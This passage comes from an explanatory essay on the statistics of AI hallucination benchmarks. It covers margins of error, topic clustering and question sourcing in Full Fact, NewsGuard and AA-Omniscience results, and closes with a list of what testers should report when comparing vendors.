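Here *K* is the number of times the tester asks each question. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, the variation between questions is 1/12 and the randomness is 1/6. With 22 questions, each asked once, the 95% margin is 21 points either way. Asking each question daily for ten weeks reduces the margin to about 12 points, and more repetition would hardly reduce it further. Many of the questions concern British public life, so the chatbots' results on them may be correlated.

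The benchmark can therefore reveal particular failures and track them over time, which is useful to anyone in Britain who asks a chatbot about voter ID, but it can't support a general ranking of vendors. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity will publish the full results, which would let others calculate paired differences.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested 11 chatbots in May 2026 on ten false claims then circulating in the news. If each claim counts as one question, the 95% Wilson interval for a chatbot that repeated none of the ten still includes repeat rates of up to 28% for such claims.

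### What a large test can and can't settle

AA-Omniscience avoids most of these problems because it is large. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times on the original 6,000 questions, and each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. They almost certainly mean on a scale from −1 to 1, because on the published scale from −100 to 100, changing a single answer would move the score by more than that. The standard deviation on the published scale would then be below half a point.

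The scores vary little between runs, which is good evidence that running the test once is enough for these questions. The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty, which repeated runs don't measure. For Claude 4.1 Opus, which got 36% right and 31% wrong, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.1 points, at least twice the variation between runs.

The revised test has half as many questions, so its margins of error are wider. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Without pairing, the 95% margin is about ±3.4 points for the 6-point gap between Carbon and Opus, and ±4 for the 2-point gap between Opus and Fable. Carbon's lead is therefore probably real, but the order of the two Claude models could be due to chance, though paired results might distinguish them.

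These margins are calculated as if the questions were independent. If the revised test still has the original 42 topics, each has about 70 questions, enough for even a small correlation within topics to widen the margins noticeably. At a *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect would be 2.4 and the margin on Carbon's lead would grow to about ±5.3 points, only slightly smaller than the lead itself.

Models' scores on the public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on which questions were chosen. But a correlation this high is easier to get when models' scores vary widely. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a model's public and private scores could still typically differ by about 3 points, enough to change the order of models with close scores.

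Some of the agreement may also come from how the company chose the public questions. Jackson and colleagues selected a tenth of the original test to make public, choosing questions on which models scored about the same as on the whole test. They warn that this subset, which has 600 questions or about 14 per topic, is too small for conclusions about individual domains.

The public and private questions come from the same process. In the original test, GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the questions, which were in English and relied heavily on sources from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might suit models in its own family. Two samples from this process should agree closely even if both favour the same models, so a high correlation shows that the result is repeatable, but not that it would hold for questions from other sources or in other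 languages.

Results within the test suggest that rankings can depend heavily on the subject. At launch, the leaders in the six domains came from three companies, and Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. xAI would have led a test limited to health and science, while Anthropic would have led one limited to law and software.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. With about 1,000 questions per domain, two leading models would need to differ by around 7 points in net score for an unpaired comparison to tell them apart. The published domain chart shows only relative positions, so a reader can't tell which leads were that large. A test with only ten law questions would leave far more doubt about which model is best at law.

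### What a comparison should report

A tester who wants to claim that one vendor's models hallucinate less than another's should publish at least the following:

- The exact version of each model, the date, the reasoning setting, whether the model could search, and what the instructions said about abstaining. Several models per vendor are necessary, because a single one can't show whether a difference belongs to the family or to one release.
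- The number of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained answers for every model. Readers can then calculate any of the competing "hallucination rates" themselves.
- Each model's result on each question, with a topic label, or at least the paired differences and the results on shared misses if the questions must stay private.
- How many topics there were and how the tester chose them. With a fixed budget, one or two questions on each of many topics are better than ten on each of a few.
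- Confidence intervals that allow for the grouping, and a method suited to small numbers where the counts are small.
- How many times each model answered each question, with the variation between runs separate from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions.
- How many models and pairs the tester compared, and which comparisons the tester had planned in advance.

If the claim is meant to apply beyond the topics tested, the tester should also repeat the comparison on questions that someone else wrote from different sources. Getting the same result on those questions would be much stronger evidence than getting it on another thousand questions from the original process.
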